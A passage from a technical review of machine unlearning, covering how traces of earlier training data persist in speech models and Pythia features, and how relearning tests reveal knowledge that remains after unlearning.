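Children adopted from abroad often lose their birth language, yet some relearn its sounds unusually fast as adults. In *Lost but not erased*, Peter Plantinga, Charlotte Moore and colleagues asked whether ordinary learning could produce this pattern without a biological critical period. They used speech-recognition models with 109 million parameters. A 12-layer encoder turns a recording into activations, and a decoder turns these into text, one piece of a word at a time.

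The languages were English, French and German, with about 1,000 hours of recordings for each. In most experiments the switch came after 8,400 updates, when the models could transcribe their first language moderately well. German models, for example, got 14% of words wrong. After the switch, each model kept all its parameters and trained only on its second language. Only the recordings and the list of word pieces changed.

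Plantinga and colleagues left out the usual learning-rate decay to avoid the complication it caused in the blur experiments. The rate rose over the first 12,000 updates and then stayed constant, so the model never trained on the first language at the full rate.

After training switched from German to French, the model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. The decoder scored 25.4% on shuffled audio, so by then it was predicting from the preceding text alone. In French, the model reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

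Plantinga and colleagues measured the German score by connecting the changing encoder to the decoder of a German-only model. That combination fails if the encoder has lost its information about German, or if the encoder still has it in a form that the old decoder cannot read. The score therefore doesn't show that the encoder had lost all its information about German.

If the German recordings are the forget set, the French-only model is the model retrained without it. The study also includes a control trained on English before French, which replaces the forget set with other data. The study therefore has both kinds of comparison model for the counterfactual test.

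### Traces in the first four layers

Plantinga and colleagues compared networks by which recordings produced similar activations in each one. Comparing the activations number by number would reveal little, because two networks can hold the same information along different axes. They took 500 German recordings that no model had trained on, averaged each one's activations over time, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair, which gave 124,750 similarities for each layer of each model. The rank correlation $\rho$ between two models' lists measures how closely their rankings of the pairs match.

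The results are on a scale where 0% is the similarity between a German-only and a French-only model, and 100% is the similarity between two models of the same language with different random seeds. In layers 1 to 4, the model that switched from German to French scored 8.3% for similarity to German-only models (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). The score levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French. The English-then-French control scored 6.3% (2.4% to 10.2%) on the same test, so much of this trace could come from early training on any related language.

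The second measurement was a phoneme probe. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish words, such as the vowels in "dig" and "dog". Plantinga and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a simple linear classifier on each layer to identify the phoneme in every short slice of audio. The classifiers identified German phonemes better from the model that had once learned German than from the French-only model. The advantage was largest in layers 1 to 4, smaller in layers 5 to 8, and absent in layers 9 to 12.

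The probe also distinguished the former German model from the control. Across six combinations of first and second language, models trained early on the tested language had an advantage over the control in layers 1 to 8 (one-sided p = 0.016). This is the lowest p-value the test can give with six pairs (1/64), and it occurs only when all six differences are in the same direction.

More exposure to the first language did not always leave a larger trace. For this comparison, Plantinga and colleagues used the score

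$$\frac{\rho(M_a, M_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \rho(M_{\mathrm{pre}}, M_{\mathrm{post}})}{1 - \rho(M_{\mathrm{pre}}, M_{\mathrm{post}})}$$

where $M_a$ is the model that switched, and $M_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{post}}$ trained only on its first or second language. In layers 1 to 4, the average score rose from about 4% after 3,400 updates on the first language to about 8% after 5,000. It peaked between 5,000 and 6,700 updates and was falling slowly by 8,400. Three of the four language pairs followed this pattern, while the trace in English-to-French models kept growing. In the later layers the score stayed near zero.

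Koga and colleagues found a related pattern in HuBERT's ability to tell English sounds apart. Models that trained on English for longer lost more of this ability after switching to Japanese or French, while those that switched early improved. However, the researchers tested only the ninth layer, and models with more English training had more of this ability to lose.

### Relearning and layer swaps

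To test whether the traces were useful, Plantinga and colleagues trained the final models on German again. The model that had learned German earlier reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the control.

Early training on English therefore saved less than 2% of the updates. By the similarity measure, the control's trace was about three quarters as large as the former German model's, but its relearning advantage was only about an eighth as large. Relearning speed measures what a model retains only indirectly, but the control makes it hard to attribute the former German model's advantage to a general benefit of having learned another language first.

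They then swapped groups of encoder layers between the former German model and the French-only model. They briefly trained the first and last fully connected parts of the transplanted layers on French, keeping everything else frozen, because layers from one network don't fit directly into another. Both models went through the same procedure before relearning German.

Exchanging layers 1 to 4 left the smallest difference in relearning speed. According to the paper's abstract, the advantage disappeared, but the detailed results support only the weaker claim that these layers mattered most. If these layers held the entire advantage, exchanging them should have transferred it to the French-only model. The smaller difference suggests that other layers contributed too, or that the exchange damaged part of the trace.

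Replacing weights can also locate early structure that hinders later learning. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained small language models on plain text before adding passages of repeated tokens, which normally teach a model to copy from earlier in the text. Models trained too long on plain text no longer learned to copy. Resetting the query and key weights, which determine where attention heads draw information from, restored the ability to learn copying in all six runs. Resetting the value weights, which affect what information the heads pass on, did not restore it in any of six runs. But this structure came from ordinary text in general, so it is not evidence that a particular forget set had a lasting effect.

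### Features that last through training

The Pythia study used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into a large set of features that are mostly inactive at any moment. If $x$ is the vector of activations at one token, the autoencoder calculates

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

and learns to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the activations.

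In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven points in training, from step 0 to step 143,000. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, with 32 active at a time. To track features, they recorded how strongly each one responded to the same 20,000 tokens at consecutive checkpoints. They paired features one to one across those checkpoints, choosing the set of pairs with the highest total correlation and rejecting any pair with a correlation below 0.5.

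They focused mainly on features that responded to a wide range of text, including many of the tokens that activated narrower features. They called such a feature a persistent carrier if it was present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger were present. The smaller model's loss was still above 5 at that point, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

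The definition partly guarantees this result. A feature that first appears after step 40,000 cannot be present in four checkpoints, because only three remain. Stecher and colleagues also report that when they required a feature to be present in all six checkpoints, every carrier in the smaller model was present by step 1,000. This is true by definition, because step 1,000 is the first checkpoint.

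Their survival figures are better evidence that broader features tend to last longer. Among features present at step 1,000 in the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter lasted until the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The larger model showed a similar difference.

### What happens without the carriers

To measure how much the model relied on the carriers, Stecher and colleagues removed them all at once from the four layers and recorded how much the loss rose. They did the same for similar numbers of features from two comparison groups. Features in the first group were as broad as the carriers but less persistent. Those in the second were active about as often as the carriers but had no narrower features beneath them.

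| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| No narrower features beneath them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A rise of 0.90 typically cuts the probability of the correct token to about 41% of its previous value, so the carriers clearly matter. It is less certain whether their persistence explains this. In the smaller model, the intervals for the carriers and the less persistent broad features overlap widely. In the larger model, the two groups clearly differ, but the third group, which should have had almost no effect, mattered more than the less persistent broad features.

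Nearly all the effect in the smaller model came from 19 hard-to-interpret carriers, many of which respond to encoding errors or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and sentence openings, raised it by only 0.001.

After step 1,000, the carriers changed little in what they responded to, but their directions in the network changed almost completely. Restoring the step-1,000 directions in the finished models raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the carriers did.

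This persistence is weaker than the persistence view predicts, because the early directions changed a great deal instead of being held in place by later features. Later learning must have adjusted to those changes. A feature that responds to the first word of a sentence at both step 1,000 and step 143,000 counts as the same feature, even if the network represents it quite differently. Almost any good language model would need to distinguish the first word of a sentence from other words.

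The method also failed on one of the eight layers, layer 11 of Pythia-160M. The number of active features there fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and Stecher and colleagues found no carriers. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. They traced the failure to a real change in the layer's activations, but it still shows that a standard autoencoder can stop working partway through training.

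### How much depends on the autoencoder

Two autoencoders trained on the same network can divide its activations into different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were the same across seeds. Autoencoders that use TopK, as in the Pythia study, were more sensitive to the seed than an older type. When a feature seems to disappear between two checkpoints, the second autoencoder may therefore just not have learned it.

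This could also explain why persistent features seem more important. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of a finished GPT-2 model. Features that reappeared with nearly every seed carried most of the information needed to predict the next token. Those that almost never reappeared mattered much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

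Training history could not have caused that gap, because every autoencoder used the same finished model. If the less persistent features in the Pythia study were often ones that autoencoders find unreliably, a similar gap would appear there. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds and found a similar number of carriers, but this result fits both explanations. A better control would compare carriers with less persistent features that several autoencoders reliably find at the same checkpoint.

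Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints, so there are no separate sets to match. They estimated how much each feature helped Pythia-1B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, then divided the feature's total importance among three checkpoints. The first came after a billion tokens, or roughly 500 steps.

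In this analysis, some early features lasted and others faded. A feature for the word "woman" had 55% of its importance at the first checkpoint, 10% after 4 billion tokens, and 34% at the end of training. A feature for words ending in "-ists" had 45%, 41% and 14% at the same three points. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its importance at the end. In general, features for particular word pieces came first and more abstract grammatical ones came later. A feature can lose most of its importance and then regain some of it, so a persistence rule based on a few checkpoints may miss changes between them.

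### Structure owed to initialization

Some lasting structure exists before the network sees any data. About 35% of the carriers in Pythia-160M and 31% of those in Pythia-410M were already weakly active at step 0, when the weights were still random. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 39–40% for Pythia-160M.) Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training partly strengthens patterns that were already present.

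The autoencoder could be responsible for some of these too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the same autoencoder settings on Pythia models with random weights, including the original models at step 0. In many cases, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. Most of the features from the random models responded to only one or a few tokens. A random network still gives each token a consistent internal pattern, so an autoencoder can find features that reflect the text alone.

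*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on autoencoders. The researchers fed random sequences to small language models with random weights and found that each model strongly favoured certain outputs, depending on its seed. They then trained models with four different seeds on the same tokens, about 10 billion of them, in the same order. Each trained model's final-layer activations on random inputs were still weakly correlated with those of its untrained version (p < 0.01), but the four comparisons between models with different seeds showed no significant correlation. The initial weights therefore leave a mark that can identify a trained model, although this does not show that the mark affects the model's abilities.

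How much a network's initial weights still affect it after training depends on how it is trained. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the initial weights in image classifiers. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from about 59% to 85% depending on the scale, even though every network fitted its training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs barely changed this gap. It shrank to 4.3 percentage points with Adam and disappeared with a well-tuned recipe that included a higher learning rate and weight decay.

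Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten. For weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the relevant quantity is

$$\mathcal{T} = \lambda \sum_k \eta_k$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. If weight decay acted alone, it would leave a fraction of roughly $e^{-\mathcal{T}}$ of the initial weights, or less than 1% when $\mathcal{T}$ is 5.

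These results are compatible with a lasting effect of the random seed, because Das and colleagues varied only the overall scale of the initial weights. Training can erase that scale while keeping some of the initial pattern, just as weight decay preserves the head start in the earlier two-path example.

A model retrained from the same random weights would start with the same pattern, whether or not its training data included the forget set. An unlearning method therefore does not need to remove structure that comes from initialization. But someone who inspects only the finished model cannot tell this structure apart from structure that early data created.

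### Whether the structure comes from particular data

The speech study links at least part of its trace to German in particular, since the phoneme probe and the relearning test both show an effect of German beyond that of early English. The similarity measure alone does not show this. The effect is small, and the conditions favoured it because German was the model's entire training set for 8,400 updates, rather than a small part of a mixture. The study also covered only three fairly closely related languages, with as few as three random seeds per condition.

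In the Pythia study, Stecher and colleagues did not remove any text and retrain, and they describe their evidence as correlational. By the end of training, 64% of the active features in the smaller model were connected to a carrier, directly or through other features, because they tended to respond to the same tokens. This pattern resembles scaffolding but doesn't establish it, since features can respond to the same tokens without one depending on the other.

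Influence functions could help trace the carriers to their source in the training data. Chen and colleagues have tried their attribution method on sparse autoencoder features, but only in preliminary examples. Many carriers would probably survive the removal of any one set of documents, as induction heads did. A feature for sentence openings, for example, could develop from almost any English text. A feature for fragments of Korean characters is more likely to depend on specific data, because a model trained without Korean or other text that produces the same fragments would be unlikely to develop it.

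Neither study applied an unlearning method. In the speech models, ordinary training on French was enough to make the old German decoder useless, but left traces of the German training in the first four layers. It is unknown whether gradient ascent on the German recordings would remove those traces or mainly disrupt the later layers.

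## What relearning tests show about unlearned models

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model on the material it should have forgotten and measures how quickly its performance returns. The idea comes from psychology. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and measured how much less work it took to learn them again. The reduction, called savings, can reveal a memory even when a person recalls nothing.

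For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $T(\theta)$ be the number of training steps it needs to reach a chosen score on the forgotten material. The savings of an unlearned model $\theta_u$ over a retrained model $\theta_r$ are

$$S = 1 - \frac{T(\theta_u)}{T(\theta_r)}.$$

If the retrained model needs 1,000 steps and the unlearned model needs 600, the savings are 40%. The former German speech model showed the same kind of savings relative to the French-only model.

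### What can make relearning fast

Fast relearning can have several causes. The forgotten content may still be in the weights but blocked from affecting the output. The model may retain related material from the retain set, such as the rest of biology after losing one topic. Features that help with almost any text, such as those for tracking grammar, also speed up new learning. Unlearning may have changed the weights so little that almost any further training reverses the change. Scaffolding from the forget set would also speed up relearning.

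The retrained model is the right control because it has the same related knowledge and much the same general features as the unlearned model, so neither should give the unlearned model much advantage. A network with random weights has neither, so almost any trained model will learn the removed data faster.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows what can go wrong without this control. Image classifiers retrained without one class got none of that class's images right. An earlier relearning method raised their accuracy on the missing class to between 39% and 86%, depending on the class, even though the models had no knowledge of it to recover. The paper's own method still raised it to between 4% and 54%.

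An unlearned model may also relearn faster than a retrained one because it is familiar with the names and question formats in the forget set. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated this familiarity from memory of the facts themselves, using 576 invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Some copies of the model learned a fact correctly. Others saw its subject and answer just as often but never learned that they belonged together. A third group learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones.

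The copies that had learned the correct fact relearned it faster than those that had only seen its parts. They needed about 18% fewer updates than were needed for facts the model had never seen. Learning a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question could not explain the result. The copies that had learned the fact started relearning with a small lead, but their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for it. Zhou tested ordinary forgetting, not an unlearning method, but the same design could show whether faster relearning after unlearning is specific to the deleted facts.

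An invented example shows how two models with equal outputs can relearn at different speeds. Let the score on the forgotten material be $f = ab$, where $a$ is the strength of a feature and $b$ is the strength of its connection to the output. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-f)^2$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-f), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-f).$$

Suppose unlearning cuts the connection but leaves the feature intact, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0.01$. The retrained model never developed the feature properly and has $a = b = 0.1$. Both models score 0.01. The unlearned model reaches 0.9 in 1.49 units of time, 56% less than the 3.40 the retrained model takes. The connection grows at a rate proportional to $a$, so it recovers quickly when the feature is strong.

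If training on the retain set alone would have produced the feature, the retrained model also starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.01$. Savings are then zero, and by the counterfactual test there was nothing to remove.

### Matching the retrained model's outputs

Lee and colleagues made this comparison with their bilingual English–Korean model, which has 100 million parameters, and its English-only counterpart. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

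$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_r \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_r(v) \log \frac{p_r(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

where $p_r(v)$ and $p_\theta(v)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the next token $v$. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and in this experiment it fell almost to zero.

Nobody would unlearn this way in practice, because anyone who has the retrained model can use it instead. Lee and colleagues wanted to find out how well unlearning could work if it achieved its usual goal perfectly. As a control, they also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same predictions.

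They then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two, even though its outputs had matched the English-only model's before fine-tuning. The model that had started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This pattern held at every learning rate tested, and also in the arithmetic version of the experiment, where the forget set was multiplication and division.

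The two students had copied the same teacher and differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from weights it kept. The advantage is less likely to have come from better general features learned from the model's extra training text, because the arithmetic version showed the same pattern with equal lengths of training.

The matched model nearly satisfies retrain equivalence, at least on the kinds of text used for matching, but it still fails the relearning test. Models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes answers on the forget set as uncertain as possible also relearned quickly.

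This is strong evidence that removing an ability from a model's outputs can leave something useful in its weights, but it doesn't show what remains. The bilingual model could have kept Korean words and grammar, or structure that it also used for English, or weights close to a solution that handled both languages. Lee and colleagues did not vary when the model first saw Korean, so the experiment doesn't test whether early data leaves more behind than late data.

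### Recovery from other data

Fine-tuning on the forget set supplies the missing answers, so fast recovery could mean that the model still has them or that it is well prepared to learn them again. Recovery after fine-tuning on data without the answers is more informative, because any answers the model could not have guessed must have come from its weights.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports relearning tests on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. A model retrained without them labelled slightly under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forget set to about the same level, but fine-tuning the unlearned models on only the retain set, which contains none of these pictures, raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning barely changed the retrained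 model's accuracy.

The pictures had to be atypical, because a retrained model recognizes nearly all typical aeroplanes anyway. Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test images that the model had never trained on.

Small changes to the weights partly explain this. The models that relearned most readily had stayed close to the original. For one method, SCRUB, accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights, but it dropped along the line between the original and retrained weights. Methods that moved the weights further resisted relearning better. Even adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning the model on the retain set helped. However, the most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy.

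However, the distance a model's weights move is a poor guide on its own. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter language model, moving its weights almost as far as their own unlearning method did. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The model looked resistant to relearning because it had forgotten little that fine-tuning could restore.

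Chen and colleagues instead measured whether unlearning had mainly changed weights that mattered more for forget-set text than for retain-set text. Across 30 models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much forgotten text returned, compared with −0.36 for distance.

In language models, recovery can depend on the form of the fine-tuning data. Earlier work with the BLUR benchmark had concluded that forgotten material returns most readily when the new data is about the same topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR's fine-tuning sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. In one test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text revived forgotten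 answers about as well as text about the character.

Yoon and colleagues then removed ten invented authors from a model trained on TOFU and tested whether fine-tuning would make it give their full names again. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the forgotten questions. The similarly worded questions consistently restored more of the missing names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on those questions were enough to restore missing names, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

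Some of the questions about the same authors included the missing names, but seeing a name helped the model less than practising the kind of question that the name answered. Unlearning therefore seems to have suppressed the model's response to that kind of question while leaving the names in its weights. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing the forget questions in many ways before unlearning them.

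### Erased clauses that remain readable

In most networks, researchers can only infer what remains in the weights after unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network learned to recognize whether an input satisfied any of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The first-layer weights visibly encode these clauses, so researchers can check whether a clause is still there after unlearning.

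Researchers used three methods to erase a clause from a network: gradient ascent, subtracting a task vector, and training a student network to imitate the original on the remaining clauses. A task vector is the change in weights from fine-tuning a model further on the unwanted material, and subtracting it is meant to remove that material. All three methods stopped the network from recognizing the target clause. The researchers then measured how many epochs of fine-tuning brought recognition back to 80%.

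| Method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned on other clauses | Change in the clause's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs; 54% of runs never recovered | Almost none |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; 17% of runs never recovered | Very small |
| Student | 17 epochs | No run recovered | No resemblance to the original |

The recovery times are medians, with a limit of 60 epochs. "Change" is the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after erasure. It was at most 0.002 for gradient ascent and about 1 for the student.

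The student is the closest model here to a retrained one. Compared with the student, gradient ascent left savings of about 59% because the clause was still in the weights. In nearly half the runs, the clause became active again without any examples of it.

Kodama and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning moved the weights at random or reversed the erasure. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the change that would restore the original weights, and let $d_f$ be the change that fine-tuning made. They split $d_f$ into a part along the line of $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

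$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}.$$

This fraction averages about 0.42 for random movement in four dimensions, as for a four-variable clause. Kodama and colleagues found values close to 1, so the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the erasure. The fraction is the same for either direction along that line, but the clause's return suggests that the weights moved back.

In these networks, fast relearning came from hidden content. The clauses often used separate variables, and the networks had only two layers, so later learning had little opportunity to build on an erased clause. The result may therefore not apply to abilities that share more structure.

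### Models that resist relearning

Some unlearned models recover much less than others. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on TOFU's retain set, its forget set, or both. They measured extraction strength, which is the fraction of a forgotten answer that a model can complete correctly once it has been given the rest. These are their results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over forget sets of different sizes:

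| Model | Usefulness before | Extraction before | After retain set | After forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Pruning | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

Every unlearned model regained some of the forgotten text, while the retrained model barely changed. After training on both sets, RMU's extraction strength had risen by 0.637, compared with 0.049 for pruning, which is Chen and colleagues' own method. Pruning sets weights to zero if they matter much more for forget-set text than for retain-set text. This made the model more resistant to relearning but considerably less useful.

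Gradient ascent had made the model almost useless. Fine-tuning on the retain set restored its usefulness to 0.598 but also brought back forgotten text. The columns are less comparable with one another than the rows are, because fine-tuning on the small forget set involved far fewer updates.

Pruning also illustrates a limit of tests that use only retained data. The gradient for a weight in a linear layer has the activation of its input as a factor, so if that input is inactive on retained text, fine-tuning on that text cannot change the weight. An unlearning method can therefore resist fine-tuning on retained data by changing such weights, but be less resistant to fine-tuning on the forget set.

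JensUn is a more encouraging case. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trained models to answer forgotten questions with "No idea" while keeping their original predictions on the retain set. Their loss, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, starts gently. If $q$ is the model's probability for the desired refusal token, the total size of the loss gradient across the model's output scores is

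$$q\,(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

For $q = 0.001$, this is about 0.007, compared with almost 2 for the usual Kullback–Leibler loss. The model therefore changes less early in unlearning and stays more useful.

Singh and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every paraphrased question about it. By that standard, JensUn reduced accuracy on their set of little-known facts to 0%. After 400 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the retain set or on unrelated topics restored little of the missing knowledge. When the fine-tuning data included part of the forget set, the model still recovered little or nothing of the rest. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that an updated version, JensUn++, also showed no relearning from harmless data after unlearning several topics in succession.

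These results are evidence that unlearned knowledge does not always return easily. Recovery of the remaining facts is a good test for hidden content, because learning one invented or obscure fact should not teach a model another. But the test can miss scaffolding, which could help a model learn those facts from new examples without enabling it to state them before seeing the examples.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearned models directly with a retrained one by fine-tuning them on TOFU's forget set. Models unlearned with the paper's method relearned the set more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but they resisted relearning less than the retrained model did.

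A model may also resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied the same relearning procedure to 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in accuracy on WMDP. It compared this change with how much unlearning had altered each model's Fisher information on the forgotten material and on unrelated text.

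Three methods had barely changed the model, so it regained less than 1 percentage point after relearning. Five others, including NPO, SimNPO and RMU, had changed it mainly on hazardous material and related subjects, and it regained 6 to 30 points.

The remaining three, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, regained at most about 1 point, but this does not show successful removal because the models had collapsed. On unrelated text, their Fisher information had changed by 11–15%, and their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had increased by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Fine-tuning repaired the damaged gradient ascent model in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so more training might have restored hazardous knowledge here too.

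A fair comparison of unlearning methods needs models that remain useful and have forgotten similar amounts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) matches models by their accuracy on the forgotten material before relearning begins. Models trained with its proposed method still recovered less of that material than models trained with the comparison method, so a difference in starting accuracy does not explain the improvement.

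### How suppression can hide structure

Slow relearning is hard to interpret even in a working model, because training may first have to undo the suppression. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using a four-level artificial grammar. In the main experiment, each symbol could expand into any of six pairs of symbols on the level below. After the model had learned all six, they fine-tuned it on text that used only three.

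The model quickly stopped producing the deleted expansions, but it could still interpret them in its context for orders of magnitude more training steps. When Luo and colleagues trained such a model on the full grammar again, it relearned the upper three levels faster than a network starting from random weights, with the largest advantage at the top. But it was slower at the bottom level, where the random network could learn the simple patterns almost immediately and had no suppression to undo.

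Relearning time also increased while a simple classifier could still decode the deleted rules' meanings from the activations almost perfectly. Relearning speed therefore reflects both how much structure the model has kept and how strongly training has suppressed its use. The experiment used only one seed. It also lacked a network trained only on the remaining rules, so some of the advantage may have come from general knowledge of the grammar.

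With enough further training, the internal structure did fade. Luo and colleagues attribute the fading to random variation in the updates. A steady push of size $\eta$ per step moves a weight a distance $d$ in about $d/\eta$ steps, but pushes of the same size in random directions take about $(d/\eta)^2$ steps. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times as fast and the loss of structure nine times as fast. Their measurements fit both predictions.

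They saw a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but at first it could recover French immediately. Once its internal representation of French had deteriorated, relearning became much harder. Ordinary training can thus erase structure that it initially only suppresses, although erasing it may take far more steps than changing the model's behaviour.

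### Telling hidden content from scaffolding

None of these results shows that fast relearning comes from scaffolding. The recovery of answers that were absent from the retraining data suggests that the content was still hidden in the model, and Kodama and colleagues found that content in the weights. The output-matching experiment is consistent with both explanations.

What unlearning would have to change depends on which explanation is right. Removing hidden Korean content should leave the model's English largely intact, but removing scaffolding would not.

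A better test would teach the unlearned and retrained models something new that needs the same structure but none of the forgotten content. If Korean is the forget set, researchers could invent a language with Korean-like grammar and an entirely new vocabulary. They could also invent a control language of similar difficulty with a different grammar. The possible causes make different predictions about whether the unlearned model would learn each language faster than the retrained one:

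| What the unlearned model has kept | Korean | New language, Korean-like grammar | New language, different grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean vocabulary and facts | Faster | No difference | No difference |
| Structure specific to Korean grammar | Faster | Faster | No difference |
| Generally better features | Faster | Faster | Faster |

The savings on the similar invented language minus the savings on the different one, $S_{\text{similar}} - S_{\text{different}}$, would estimate the advantage specific to Korean-like structure. The experiment should use several seeds. It should also match the models' outputs first, as Lee and colleagues did, because suppression of Korean might otherwise extend to the similar invented language and hide the advantage.

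Even a clear advantage would not establish scaffolding, because the model might have kept an unused piece of Korean grammar that happened to help with the new language. Researchers would also need to disable the parts responsible for the advantage and check whether the model's English got worse, which would show that those parts were supporting English too.

The stack experiment by Shinnick and colleagues already has much of this design, because the stack data helped with later reasoning questions without containing their answers. A direct next step would be to apply gradient ascent to the stack data and then repeat the reasoning training. If the advantage remained after the models could no longer predict stacks, unlearning would have removed the direct influence of the stack data but not its scaffolding influence.

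## Whether gradient-based unlearning can reverse effects that depend on training order

In the stack experiment, the model would learn the forget set first. Yu and colleagues studied whether a forget set's position in training changes how unlearning affects it. Their evidence is the theorem on linear models mentioned earlier and experiments on language models.

### Two training orders in a linear model

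The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data. Training has two stages, one on dataset $A$ and one on dataset $B$. Each stage minimizes

$$\|X\theta - y\|_2^2 + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{prev}}\|_2^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the correct answers, and $\theta_{\mathrm{prev}}$ the weights from the previous stage. The penalty $\mu$ discourages the model from moving further than the new data requires, so the earlier stage can leave a mark. Starting from zero, training on $A$ and then $B$ gives weights $\theta_{AB}$, and the opposite order gives $\theta_{BA}$. For data drawn at random from continuous distributions, the two differ with probability one.

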